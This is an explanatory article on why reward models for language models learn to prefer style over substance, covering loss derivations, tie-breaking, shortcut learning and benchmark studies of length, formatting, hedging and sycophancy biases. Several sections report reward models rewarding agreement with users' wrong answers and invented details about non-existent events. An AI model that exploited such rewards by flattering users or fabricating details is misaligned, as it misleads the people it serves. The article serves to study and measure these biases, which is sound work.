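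Training starts with both weights at zero, so the model initially gives every answer a 50% chance. The loss then pushes each weight in proportion to its average difference, m₁ or m₂. If the chosen answers have more style on average, the style weight starts to rise at the first training step. Moya and colleagues call this early-training drift. In the near-ties example, m₁ is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04 and m₂ is 0.65 − 0.35 = 0.30, so the first push on the style weight is 7.5 times as strong as the push on the substance weight.

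The drift alone does not determine where the weights end up, since later steps could reverse it. To find the end point, Moya and colleagues replace the logistic curve with a straight line, which is accurate as long as the predicted score gaps stay well below 1. The weights stop changing when

b = 2(v₁m₂ − k·m₁) / (v₁v₂ − k²)

a = 2(v₂m₁ − k·m₂) / (v₁v₂ − k²)

In the near-ties example, v₁ and v₂ are 1 and k is 0. The formula gives 0.60 for style and 0.08 for substance, close to the exact values of 0.62 and 0.09.

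The straight-line approximation is less accurate on the second example, where some score gaps are above 2. It gives weights of 0.42 for style and 1.6 for substance, while the exact values are 0.535 and 2.31. The logistic curve flattens at large gaps, so clear pairs constrain the weights less than they would if the curve were straight. A correction proposed in an appendix multiplies both weights by a factor that accounts for the average flattening, about 1.3 here, which brings them to 0.55 and 2.1.

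The formula for b has two terms, one for each channel in the paper's Theorem 4.1. The term v₁m₂ is the mean bias, which is present whenever the chosen answers have more or less style on average than the rejected ones. The term k·m₁ is the correlation leakage, which is present whenever style and substance are correlated. According to the theorem, if either m₂ or k is nonzero, the style weight is "generically" nonzero too, provided that no feature is an exact combination of the others.

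The "leakage" term has a minus sign, so it lowers the style weight if better answers tend to have more style, although its name suggests that credit for substance spills over to style. Suppose that better answers are usually longer, yet the chosen answers are no longer than the rejected ones on average. The mean bias is then zero, and the formula gives length a negative weight. That weight accurately describes the raters, who must have been marking long answers down compared with short answers of the same quality.

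### When the style weight is zero

Because of the minus sign, the two channels can also cancel. To see when they do, suppose that raters care only about substance, that their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model, and that the reward model can represent substance correctly.

In a hypothetical dataset, the better answer has more style in 75% of pairs and less in the other 25%. Raters choose the better answer 60% of the time, whatever its style. The more styled answer therefore wins 60% of the first group and 40% of the second, or 55% overall. Counting wins alone would make raters appear to prefer style, even though style doesn't affect their choices.

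With differences of ±1 as before, m₁ is 0.20, m₂ is 0.10, v₁ and v₂ are 1, and k is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.50. The mean bias adds 2 × 0.10/0.75 = 0.27 to the style weight. The leakage subtracts 2 × 0.50 × 0.20/0.75, which is also 0.27, so the style weight is exactly zero.

This cancellation is no accident of the numbers. Let θ be the weight that raters give to substance. On a pair whose substance differs by x, the chance that they choose A exceeds the chance that they choose B by about θx/2. Averaging over pairs gives m₁ = θv₁/2 and m₂ = θk/2. The numerator of the style weight is then

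v₁m₂ − k·m₁ = v₁·θk/2 − k·θv₁/2 = 0

and the formula for a gives back θ. The same algebra works with many features of each kind.

This result also holds without the straight-line approximation. *Mind the Gap* (2026) proves that if labels follow a Bradley-Terry model, the best possible score is the raters' true reward. Pukdee and colleagues prove the equivalent result for the predicted probabilities. If the true reward doesn't depend on style, a model that can represent it and is trained on enough varied data will give style no weight. A correlation between style and substance makes the two harder to separate but does not by itself create a preference for style.

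The word "generically" in Theorem 4.1 allows for this exception. In the appendix proof, Moya and colleagues note that the two terms can cancel exactly, but they set the case aside as one of measure zero, meaning that someone who picked the five averages at random would almost never hit on a set that cancels. But the averages in a preference dataset come from raters' choices, and raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model on substance alone always produce averages that cancel. Moya and colleagues assume that changing only the style of an answer leaves preferences unchanged, so under their setup any raters who follow the Bradley-Terry model fall into the exception. They also say that their theory does not require Bradley-Terry raters, and the theorem's conclusion applies to other kinds of raters.

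The appendix includes a simulation with labels of this kind, in which the style weights overshot and then drifted back down. Moya and colleagues attribute the remaining weight to the failure of the straight-line approximation. But with unlimited data, the exact loss also has its minimum at zero style weight, so the remainder must come from the finite sample or the optimiser. The overshoot is expected, because early drift raises the style weights before the substance weight has grown enough to correct them.

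In practice, several things can prevent the cancellation even if raters ignore style:

- **Limits on the weights.** Developers often penalise large weights or stop training early. If the correlation between style and substance is 0.5, a mild penalty (one that adds a tenth to v₁ and v₂ in the denominator and in the terms they multiply) leaves a style weight of about 5% of the true substance weight. One of the paper's simulations used labels based only on substance but capped the size of the weights.
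- **Features that always go together.** If every more complete answer is also longer, no amount of data can show which of the two the raters wanted. An example in the paper's appendix has a substance feature and a style feature that are inseparable in this way.
- **Raters who never make mistakes.** The loss then keeps falling as the substance weight grows, so training has no natural end point. Wherever it stops, a style feature that goes along with substance still has some weight.

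### How tie-breaking prevents the cancellation

An exact tie contributes nothing to m₁, v₁ or k, because its difference in substance is zero. It still contributes to v₂. If raters settle ties in favor of style, it also contributes to m₂, which increases the mean bias without increasing the leakage term.

Take the dataset in which the two channels cancelled, and let exact ties make up half of a new, larger one. In these ties the more styled answer wins 55% of the time. The overall share of wins for style is still 55%, and m₂ is still 0.10, but m₁ falls to 0.10, v₁ to 0.50 and k to 0.25. The formula now gives

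b = 2(0.50 × 0.10 − 0.25 × 0.10) / (0.50 × 1 − 0.25²) ≈ 0.11

Both datasets show the same raw preference for style. In one, styled answers are preferred only because their substance is better, so the style weight is zero. In the other, some of the preference comes from ties, where substance cannot explain it, so the style weight is positive. A regression can distinguish the two cases if it measures substance well but not if it leaves substance out, which is why the LMSYS style weights are hard to interpret.

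The cancellation could return if raters disliked style in other pairs just enough to offset the ties. An annotation guide that penalises padding might encourage that dislike, but nothing in the loss makes the two effects balance. If raters instead toss a coin in each tie, the ties add nothing to m₂ and increase v₂. In the example with 75% and 25%, the channels would still cancel. Where a style weight already exists, such ties would shrink it, which is the idea behind the tie training that Moya and colleagues propose.

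The meaning of the positive weight on style depends on how the raters choose. If style counts a little in every comparison, their choices follow a Bradley-Terry model whose true reward includes style. The reward model has then learned their taste correctly, and the mistake is using that taste as a measure of quality. If the raters use style only to break ties, the reward model is also wrong about their taste, because it applies the style bonus to pairs where they would have ignored style.

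### The error that more data cannot remove

Theorem 5.3 in Moya and colleagues describes how well a model trained on one set of comparisons predicts preferences in another, where style may relate to choices differently. It splits the shortfall from the best possible model into two parts:

shortfall ≤ shift error + estimation error

The estimation error comes from a limited sample. It shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the number of pairs n grows, apart from a small remainder due to any penalty on large weights. The shift error is the difference between the best weights for the training data and the best weights for the new setting. More training pairs don't reduce it, because they only make the estimate of the wrong weights more precise.

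In the near-ties example, the model with a style weight of 0.62 has an average loss of 0.65 on the training raters' own choices. Its loss would rise to 0.74 on careful judges who choose the better answer as often as the original raters, 52% of the time, but don't care about bullet points. That is worse than the loss of 0.69 from giving every answer the same score. Training on another million pairs from the original raters would leave the loss on these judges at 0.74.

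The theorem applies under fairly strong conditions. Features and weights must be bounded, score gaps must stay small, and the new setting must not vary in ways that were nearly absent from training. The result also depends on the direction of the change. If the new judges liked bullet points more than the original raters did, the style weight would help predict their choices. If they liked them equally, the style weight would cause no shift error, although the model would still score many worse answers above better ones.

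"More data" in the theorem means more pairs from the same distribution. Different data can change the best weights, as the table of tie shares showed. With the same raters and taste, cutting the share of exact ties from 70% to 10% lowers the style weight from 0.535 to 0.14, whether the dataset has ten thousand pairs or ten million.

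## Why does a neural network pick up style before substance?

The weights in those examples minimise the loss. Training moves a real network towards such weights in small steps and may stop well short of them. Meta trained the *Llama 2* reward models on each pair only once because it found that longer training could lead to overfitting. In a run that short, features the network learns quickly have an advantage over those it learns slowly.

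### How much one pair changes the network

Most reward models consist of a pretrained language model with one extra layer on top. The language model turns the prompt and answer into a long list of numbers, h, known as the answer's representation. The extra layer computes the score as a weighted sum of these numbers, r = w · h + b. Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, calculated how strongly a single pair changes the weights. For the extra layer, the result is exact:

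size of update = (1 − p) × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

Here p is the probability that the model gave to the rater's choice, so 1 − p is the prediction error, which earlier set the strength of the pull on the score gap. The second factor is the distance between the two representations. For the whole network, including the language model, they derive an upper limit:

size of update ≤ (1 − p) × k × ‖h(chosen) − h(rejected)‖

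where k = √(1 + L²‖w‖²), and L limits how much the effect of the network's weights can differ between two answers with similar representations. Each training step raises the score of one answer and lowers the score of the other. If the two representations are almost the same, these changes nearly cancel.

One example is a pair of short programs that should return a number's largest prime factor. The correct program checks whether each divisor is prime. The other has a single wrong letter, so it checks whether the original number is prime and always returns 1. The programs look almost identical, so the pair causes a weak update even if the model prefers the wrong one. A refusal and a full answer to the same harmful request look very different, so they cause a strong update.

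An upper limit does not guarantee that more distant pairs cause larger updates, so Xie and colleagues measured the updates. They grouped pairs with nearly the same prediction error and found that within each group the updates grew with distance. Among the RewardBench categories, reasoning pairs had the smallest average distance and the smallest average update.

### Correcting for distance

Their corrected loss, NormBT, multiplies each pair's loss by the average distance in recent training batches divided by the pair's own distance. Compared with the ordinary loss on two small base models and two datasets, it raised accuracy on reasoning pairs by 3.3 to 7.6 percentage points and average accuracy over all categories by 1.2 to 1.7. Most of the extra correct predictions came from pairs with small distances. In a repeat with five random seeds on a smaller dataset, reasoning accuracy rose by 5.2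 points on average, while the other categories hardly changed.

RM-Bench, a public test of reward models, shows how much of this gain concerns style. Its right and wrong answers each come in three versions: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with formatting. The correct answer has the richer style on the Easy split, and the wrong answer does on the Hard split. A model trained with the ordinary loss scored 84.6% on Easy and 29.5% on Hard, while one trained with NormBT scored 83.8% and 32.5%. Equalising the size of updates therefore left most of the preference for style in place.

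### Near-ties can be close together or far apart

Xie and colleagues point out that the distance between two answers may be small because they are near-duplicates, or because they differ in a decisive detail that the network represents poorly. The ordinary loss gives both kinds of pair weak updates. NormBT strengthens the updates for both, so it could amplify noise in a dataset with many near-duplicates. Their own datasets contained few near-duplicates because they removed pairs with identical ratings.

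The two ballet answers are nearly identical, so that pair probably has little effect on training. A near-tie between a bulleted list and two paragraphs with the same content could have a large effect, because their representations may still be very different. The update depends on the total distance between the representations, whether it comes from style or substance.

The paper analyses only the size of updates, but the same calculation also gives their direction for the extra layer, where the change in w points along h(chosen) − h(rejected). If the answers differ mainly in formatting, the update mainly changes the weight on formatting. Over many such pairs, the changes largely cancel out if the labels are random and add up if ties are broken systematically. Near-ties could plausibly teach a preference for style in this way, but Xie and colleagues did not measure how much of the distance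 between answers in real near-ties comes from style.

### Features that are easy to learn

Distance also affects how fast a network learns one feature compared with another. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (Lim, Kim and Moon, 2026) uses a formula for very wide networks trained on squared error, in which the remaining error in a pattern shrinks in proportion to exp(−cλt). Here t is training time, c is the learning rate and λ measures how strongly the network responds to the pattern. In a linear model with uncorrelated features, λ is proportional to the square of a feature's scale.

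If representations vary three times as much with formatting as with correctness, λ is nine times as large for formatting. By the time the formatting weight has reached 90% of its final value, the correctness weight has reached only 23%. Both weights would eventually reach their final values, but if training stops at this point, the model relies on formatting more than its training data justify.

Simplicity bias is the tendency of networks to learn simple patterns before more complex ones, or instead of them. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) separate two properties that can make a network use a feature. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily the network can extract it from the input. They generated datasets with a core feature that predicted the label 90% of the time and a "shortcut" feature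 that predicted it less often, then amplified the shortcut in the input. With enough amplification, networks relied more on the less predictive shortcut than on the core feature. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and 64 times as strong as the core feature, deeper networks relied on it more than shallow ones did.

Length and formatting are probably easy for a language model to detect because they leave traces throughout an answer, whereas finding a logical error may require combining several distant parts of the text. In a clear pair, substance predicts the rater's choice better than style does, which can make up for its being harder to detect. In near-ties that raters consistently break by style, style is both easier to detect and more predictive.

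The two papers disagree about whether the simplest networks have this bias. Hermann and colleagues found little of it in linear networks and proved that it is absent if examples vary little around their group averages. Lim and colleagues allowed for more variation and found that a shortcut shared by most training examples had more influence even in a fully trained linear network. Reward models are deep and nonlinear, so both results suggest they are susceptible. However, both papers used synthetic data or images in their experiments, and neither tested a pretrained language model.

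Pretraining can change which features are available. *On a Benefit of Mask Language Modeling* (2021) argues that learning to fill in missing words makes a model less dependent on individual words that happen to predict a label. *Learning Which Features Matter* (2020), which studied versions of the language model RoBERTa pretrained on a million to a billion words, notes that models can represent a grammatical feature and still rely on surface patterns in later training. It concludes that they only eventually come to prefer the grammatical feature. According to *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023), earlier work could predict a feature's influence from how easily it can be extracted from a pretrained model's representations and how much evidence for it the later training data contain. On this account, near-ties supply the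 evidence for style, and better pretraining should help to the extent that it makes correctness easier to extract.

### High test accuracy can hide the problem

A reward model that relies on an easy feature can do well on held-out pairs, because the feature predicts the labels there too. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*. Causal confusion means relying on something that merely accompanies the real cause of an outcome. The researchers used a known true reward to label 52,326 pairs of robot movements, so they could check both the learned reward and the behavior it produced.

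In three tasks, the reward models scored the better movement higher in 93% to 98% of test pairs. Robots trained on these models' rewards succeeded in 10%, 60% and 1% of attempts, compared with 83%, 99% and 97% for robots trained on the true reward. In the feeding task, nearly all the training movements approached the patient's mouth from the front. The reward model learned to favor moving the spoon further in that direction, even past the mouth and behind the head. In a reaching task, high speed was slightly correlated with success in the training data, and the robot learned to spin its arm. Removing speed and other irrelevant features from the reward model's input greatly improved the robot's performance.

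The robots performed far worse with noisy labels than with perfect ones, even though test accuracy was at least as high. The noisy labels came from a simulated rater that followed the Bradley-Terry model, and so chose almost at random in close comparisons. Performance also fell far, without a loss of test accuracy, when the rater skipped pairs in which both movements were poor. In a limited dataset, random labels can obscure the comparisons that would distinguish a spurious feature from the real cause. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of causal confusion "reward confusion".

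These robots did not learn from human raters, and their reward models were small networks trained from scratch. The experiments show that accuracy on pairs resembling the training data is a poor guide to what a reward model has learned, but not how often language reward models fail this way.

### Which pairs did early reward models learn?

The clearest early evidence on language came from Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained reward models on three datasets and tracked the gap between the two answers' scores in every training pair over several passes through the data. Most gaps stayed near zero, so the models had learned little from most pairs. When a model scored one answer much higher, that answer was usually the longer one if raters had chosen it, and nearly always the longer one if they had rejected it. Yet always picking the longer answer would have matched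 only 55.7% to 63.1% of the labels.

Any model that rewards length will show larger gaps where lengths differ, so we can't tell from this pattern alone which pairs taught it to. Singhal and colleagues suspected a small set of easy pairs, so they trained new models on the pairs where the first model had shown low confidence, roughly half of each dataset. In a dataset of technical questions, the correlation between score and length fell from 0.55 to 0.31. In WebGPT, a set of long answers with human labels, it fell only from 0.72 to 0.67. The uncertain pairs in WebGPT were evidently enough to teach a strong preference for length, as one would expect if they included many near-ties that raters had settled by choosing the longer answer. Accuracy fell in all three datasets, by 3 to 10 points.

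The drop in accuracy described earlier for the *Llama 2* helpfulness model was gradual, and Meta's safety model showed it too:

| Annotator's stated preference | Helpfulness model | Safety model |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 80.7% | 94.3% |
| Better | 67.5% | 76.3% |
| Slightly better | 60.9% | 65.7% |
| Negligibly better / unsure | 54.7% | 55.3% |

Meta tested each model on its own test set. It attributes the decline to annotators' subjectivity and to the small details that separate similar answers, and reports that annotators also agreed less on such pairs. If annotators choose nearly at random, no reward model can predict their choices well, so low accuracy in the bottom row does not by itself indicate a training problem. The few percentage points of accuracy above 50% could come from substance, style or both.

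Similar wording between two answers matters less than a weak preference between them. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), four reward models' accuracy was between 3.8 points lower and 1.3 points higher on pairs of similar answers than on English-language prompts in general.

### What later work has added

More recent experiments have changed how much each pair counts in training. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) started with a reward model that scored 87.6% on RM-Bench's Easy split and 42.4% on Hard. For each of 74,508 training pairs, they estimated how giving it more weight would affect the loss on each split. They then chose weights meant to raise the loss on Easy and lower it on Hard, and retrained the model. For about 5% of pairs the calculated weight was negative, so they reversed the label.

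Accuracy rose to 56.6% on Hard, but fell to 73.6% on Easy and from 70.6% to 69.1% on pairs with matching styles. The new weights reduced the model's reliance on style without making it better at judging substance. RM-Bench was both the target and the test, so the gain on Hard may overstate the effect elsewhere. But the same weights worked on a smaller and a larger model from the same family, and partly on a model from another family, which suggests that much of the problem lies in the training pairs.

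In *DynaCF*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) studied when reward models start to rely on style. They rewrote chosen answers to neutralise surface features such as formatting and wordiness, measured how much the score gap changed, and gave less weight to pairs where it changed a lot. When they computed these weights before training, accuracy on Hard was 38.5%, compared with 41.3% for ordinary training. When they kept updating the weights during training, accuracy reached 50.0%.

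They conclude that reliance on style forms during training. Accuracy was only 40.2% when the weights were computed once, after a short warm-up, and it rose steadily as the weights were updated more often. If the pairs the model fits using style had been fixed early in training, the weights from just after the warm-up should have worked almost as well as frequently updated ones. This comparison is more telling than one with weights from an untrained reward model, whose scores would be uninformative in any case.

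## Which stylistic features do trained reward models reward?

Researchers can test a trained reward model by changing the style of an answer and measuring how the score changes. Such tests show that many reward models favor lists, bold text and confident wording. The results for length are mixed, and several recent models score padded answers below short ones.

### Changing one feature at a time

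Simply comparing the average scores of answers with and without a feature can give a misleading measure of a reward model's preference for it, as *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) explains. Suppose the most negative answers in a collection also contain the most typos. A reward model that penalises typos and ignores tone will still give negative answers lower scores on average, and collecting more answers will not remove the error.

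A counterfactual pair avoids this problem because it consists of two versions of one answer that differ in a single feature, so any difference in score must come from that feature. Ideally, both versions have the same substance, which makes them an artificial near-tie. Researchers usually have a language model rewrite the answer, but language models also make changes that nobody requested. For example, GPT-4o nearly always corrects spelling mistakes, whatever it is asked to change.

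RATE deals with this by rewriting twice. If an answer has the feature, the language model removes it and then puts it back. The estimated effect is

effect = r(feature removed, then restored) − r(feature removed)

averaged over many answers. If an answer lacks the feature, the language model adds it and then removes it. Both versions in the comparison have now passed through the rewriter, so side effects such as corrected spelling cancel out.

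Reber and colleagues tested RATE, the double-rewrite method, on film reviews. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of an initial vowel on the score, which should be zero. One misspelled review scored −7.6. Rewriting it to begin with a consonant also fixed the spelling, and the score rose to −5.6. Rewriting it again to restore the initial vowel left the score at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite therefore makes the vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. As the researchers added more typos, the estimates from average scores and single rewrites moved further from zero, but RATE's stayed close to it.

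The method assumes that the rewriter's side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that they change the score by the same amount whether or not the feature is present. The first assumption is doubtful for length, because a rewriter may add information when it lengthens an answer and remove some when it shortens one. The two versions then differ in substance, which a second rewrite does not correct.

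For several leading reward models of 2024, RATE's estimates of the effect of length were much smaller than those from average scores. Reber and colleagues conclude that "length bias" may be mainly an artefact of measurement. The company NCSOFT had trained one of these models to resist length and other biases. By RATE's estimate, this training had improved the model less than it seemed to, and the model may have started to penalise complexity.

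### Five features, judged by models and people

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used double rewrites to test length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. They tested four reward models, all trained on version 0.2 of the Skywork collection, a public set of preference pairs, and three chatbots acting as judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet). Each feature had 100 queries, and three people judged each pair. The researchers judged the vagueness pairs themselves, because those queries required knowledge of language-processing research, and paid online participants judged the rest.

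Skew is the share of pairs in which the version with more of the feature wins. Miscalibration is the share in which the reward model disagrees with the human majority.

| Feature | Skew, reward models | Skew, people | Miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about the same | 12.6% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much lower | over 50% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | under 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | over 50% |
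| Sycophancy | slightly below people's | about 50% | 40.6% |

The figure for length is an upper limit implied by the other rows and the overall average of 39.4%.

The reward models' largest skew is toward structure, which is hard to call a mistake because people share it. The models gave the jargon-heavy version the higher score slightly less than half the time, so their error was failing to penalise jargon, which people dislike, rather than favoring it.

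Miscalibration is easier to interpret alongside the disagreement expected by chance. If a model picks the jargon version 47.5% of the time and people pick it 20.9% of the time, independently of each other, they disagree on 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209 = 49% of pairs. Actual miscalibration was just over 50%, so the models' scores carried almost no information about which of these answers people would prefer. For sycophancy, where people split evenly, chance disagreement is 50%, and the models' miscalibration was somewhat lower.

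The length pairs were close to ties for the people who judged them. Bharadwaj and colleagues measured agreement by counting a 3–0 vote as 1 and a 2–1 vote as two thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would average 75%, and the participants averaged 71.9% on length. The option to declare a tie lowered their figure slightly. Despite this low agreement, the majority picked the shorter version in about two thirds of the pairs.

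Chatbot Arena's voters showed the opposite preference, probably because longer answers there usually contain more, while here a rewriter had lengthened a finished answer. Some of the rewriting did add content, though. In the paper's example, a short sentence on the benefits of exercise gains a recommended 30 minutes a day and a mention of cortisol.

### From the training labels to the scores

Bharadwaj and colleagues then looked for the same features in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one answer was structured, it was the chosen one 65.5% of the time, and when only one contained jargon, it was the chosen one 54.4% of the time. Both percentages are based on fewer than 2,500 pairs, because in some pairs both answers or neither had the feature.

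They also calculated how strongly each feature correlated with choices on the rewritten pairs. The average correlation across the five features was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. People were slightly less likely to choose an answer with more of a feature, while the reward model was noticeably more likely to score it higher. The researchers take this gap as a sign that training turns faint patterns in the data into strong preferences.

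The gap is good evidence that reward models respond to these features differently from people, but weaker evidence that training magnified the patterns in the labels. The preference for structure rose from 65.5% in the training data to 89.5% in the test, but people who saw the test pairs preferred it just as strongly. The preference for jargon fell from 54.4% to 47.5%. For length, the correlation in the training labels was about the same as in people's choices on the test pairs, and those choices favored shorter answers. A simple majority for long answers in the labels therefore probably does not explain why the reward models favored them.

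The samples are also small. With 100 pairs, the 95% margin of error is about 10 points for a percentage near 50% and about 0.2 for a correlation near zero. The 26-point difference between models and people on length is too large to be chance. A correlation of −0.12 for a single feature could easily be chance, though an average over five features is more reliable. The four reward models had the same training data and scored the same pairs, so testing all four adds less evidence than four independent tests would. All the queries were in English and had no earlier conversation.

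The chatbot judges differed from people most on length and vagueness. They also picked the more sycophantic answer about 75 to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. These differences matter for reward models because many preference datasets contain labels from such judges.

### Lower scores for longer answers

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested four newer reward models and one older one. Three of the newer models came from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), a series trained on 26 million filtered preference pairs, and the fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2). The older model came from the OpenAssistant project and was built on the small language model DeBERTa.

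Their length test used grade-school maths problems, whose answers are easy to check. For each problem they generated a wrong solution (184 words on average) and a correct one (171 words), then had a language model pad the correct solution to about 477 words. If length had no effect, the correct solution would beat the wrong one equally often with or without the padding.

| Reward model | Short correct solution wins | Padded correct solution wins | Change in points |
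|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | +34.2 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | −7.5 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | −11.8 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | −13.9 |
| Ai2, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | −25.0 |

The older model could not distinguish correct from incorrect solutions of about equal length, so its high score in the second column comes from length alone. The four newer models have the opposite bias and score shorter solutions higher. Fein and colleagues attribute this to developers having filtered the training data to remove the preference for long answers.

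Lowering the score of a padded answer is reasonable, and Bharadwaj and colleagues' participants did much the same. It becomes a mistake when it makes a wrong answer win. Some of the penalty may also be deserved, because Llama 3.1 8B, the fairly small language model that wrote the padded solutions, may have introduced errors.

Simple correlations between answer length and score give quite different results for the same five models. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, longer answers tended to score higher under all five, with correlations of 0.61 for the DeBERTa model and 0.27 to 0.47 for the newer four. Those figures pool answers to different prompts. Fein and colleagues also had each model score 64 answers to the same prompt. On general prompts, the correlation was 0.17 for the DeBERTa model and between −0.06 and 0.13 for the others. On maths problems, it was 0.30 for the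 DeBERTa model and within 0.03 of zero for the others.

Much of the apparent preference for length in newer models therefore comes from differences between prompts, which supports the warning in *RATE* about average scores. The preference reverses for padded maths solutions, which these models penalise, but three of the four still slightly favour longer answers to general prompts.

### Hedging, agreement and familiar styles

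Fein and colleagues tested hedging by starting an answer with "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" instead of "The answer is". A correct answer should score higher than a wrong one, whichever opening each one uses. When the correct answer was hedged and the wrong one was not, accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 percentage points. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for the DeBERTa model to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

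Another test compared the same wrong answer with and without hedging. The hedged version should win because it is less misleading, but on multiple-choice maths it won in less than 6% of cases under each of the four newer models. The one clear exception across the four datasets was Ai2's model, which preferred the hedged version 62.6% of the time on a set of trivia questions with plausible wrong options. Otherwise, the models consistently penalised hedging, and the newer ones usually penalised it more.

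To test for sycophancy, the researchers took questions that the reward model otherwise got right and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the models favored agreeing with it in 24% to 63% of cases. This failure is more serious than the one Bharadwaj and colleagues tested for, because the sycophantic response here was wrong, whereas in their pairs it only validated the user more warmly.

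The last test asked whether reward models favor text that resembles the output of particular language models. For a language model m,

familiarity to m = log-probability per byte under m − median of the same quantity under nine other models

Subtracting the median removes what makes a text predictable to every model, a quality close to the typicality that Zhang and colleagues measured. The remainder measures how much the text resembles m's own style. Fein and colleagues correlated this measure with the reward for 4,800 answers from 24 language models.

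The correlations were weak on average, at 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute size, but some were larger. All five reward models tended to give higher scores to text that was more likely under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations of 0.18 to 0.37. For likelihood under Llama 2 7B, the sign varied, from −0.21 for the Skywork Llama reward model to +0.16 for the DeBERTa one. Since these are correlations and not counterfactual tests, text quality may explain part of them. Text that is likely under Qwen2.5 may be better than text that is likely under Llama 2, an older model.

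### Style against correctness

*RM-Bench* measures how often style outweighs correctness, and on its Hard split the wrong answer has the richer style. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) aimed to make the right and wrong answers differ in small details. For example, one reward model gave a score of 4.48 to a correct answer saying that Schrödinger's cat illustrates quantum superposition. Replacing "superposition" with "entanglement" makes the answer wrong, but lowered the score only to 4.47. Adding a final clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics then raised the wrong answer's score to 4.66, above that of the correct answer.

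Of the nearly 40 reward models in the original test, the one with the highest overall average scored 46.6% on the Hard split, below the 50% expected from guessing. It scored 28.4% on Hard questions in maths and 30.7% in code. It had trouble judging substance in those subjects generally, averaging 60.6% and 54.5% over all splits. In safety, where the difference between a refusal and a harmful answer is obvious, it averaged 95.7%. Style therefore had the most influence where the model could barely tell the answers apart on substance, much as it does for human raters.

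Scores have since risen sharply. The table includes a rough way to separate two possible reasons for a model's improvement. It assumes that score gaps between right and wrong answers follow a logistic distribution across questions, and that richer style shifts every gap by the same amount. Under these assumptions, the log-odds of accuracy on the Normal split, where styles match, measure the effect of substance, and half the difference in log-odds between Easy and Hard measures the effect of style.

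| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance effect | Style effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Mistral-7B (2024 test) | 88.6% | 67.1% | 34.9% | 0.7 | 1.3 |
| Skywork-Reward, Llama 8B (2024 test) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Skywork V2, Qwen 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B (2025) | 97.0% | 95.0% | 86.5% | 2.9 | 0.8 |
| Skywork V2, Llama 8B, 40M pairs (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.4 | 0.5 |

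Between the 2024 Skywork model and the best one from 2025, the style effect halved and the substance effect tripled. Under the same assumptions, the larger substance effect alone would have raised the 2024 model's Hard score from 46.6% to about 91%, compared with about 64% for the smaller style effect alone. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from recognizing correct answers better, although *Skywork-Reward-V2* presents these results as resistance to style biases. Such a model could still favor style in a near-tie, where the answers differ little or not at all in substance.

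The gains also depend on the training data. In 2026, Wang and colleagues trained the starting model for *Patterning in Practice* on the older Skywork collection, and it still did worse than chance on Hard.

RM-Bench isolates style less strictly than RATE does, because GPT-4o produced the short versions by summarising the long ones, so they contain less detail. On chat questions, the short answers average 40 tokens, while the formatted wrong answers average 489. Part of the "style effect" may therefore be a preference for detail. Not every model favors the richer style. SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct, a language model used as a reward model through DPO's formula, scored 69.4% on Hard and 57.5% on Easy.

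### Searching for features that nobody listed

All these tests start from a list of suspected features. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) automated the search for such features in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*. A language model reads scored answers and proposes features that might raise the reward. Other language models then write counterfactual pairs for each proposed feature. The search keeps the features that raise the reward most and win the fewest comparisons judged by Claude Sonnet 4.5, then generates variations on them. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the average reward but wins less than half of these comparisons.

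They applied this to the Skywork V2 Llama 8B model on 20 topics, such as requests for debugging help and questions about the assistant's political opinions. The search produced 17 candidates, and 10 of them held up on new prompts. One finding began with a typo in a sampled answer. Spelling errors lowered the reward, but extra spaces between words, one of the variations, raised it by 0.91. Triple spaces raised it by 0.41, even though the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time.

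When users asked about events that never happened, adding plausible invented details to an answer raised its reward by 2.5 points, but the judge preferred the version with those details only 16% of the time. Fein and colleagues report that the rewards for good and bad answers on RewardBench 2 differ by at least 3.6 points on average under each Skywork V2 model. Invented details could therefore outweigh a substantial difference in quality, while triple spaces could decide only fairly close comparisons.

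Wang and colleagues also checked seven formatting features on the same reward model. On a broad mix of prompts, only bold text raised the reward. On requests for how-to guides, lists did too. This preference may be appropriate, since lists are useful in instructions. A test that pooled all prompts would have missed it. The main weakness of the method is that a language model decides what counts as undesirable, and Bharadwaj and colleagues found that such judges have their own style preferences. Wang and colleagues also checked the candidates by hand.

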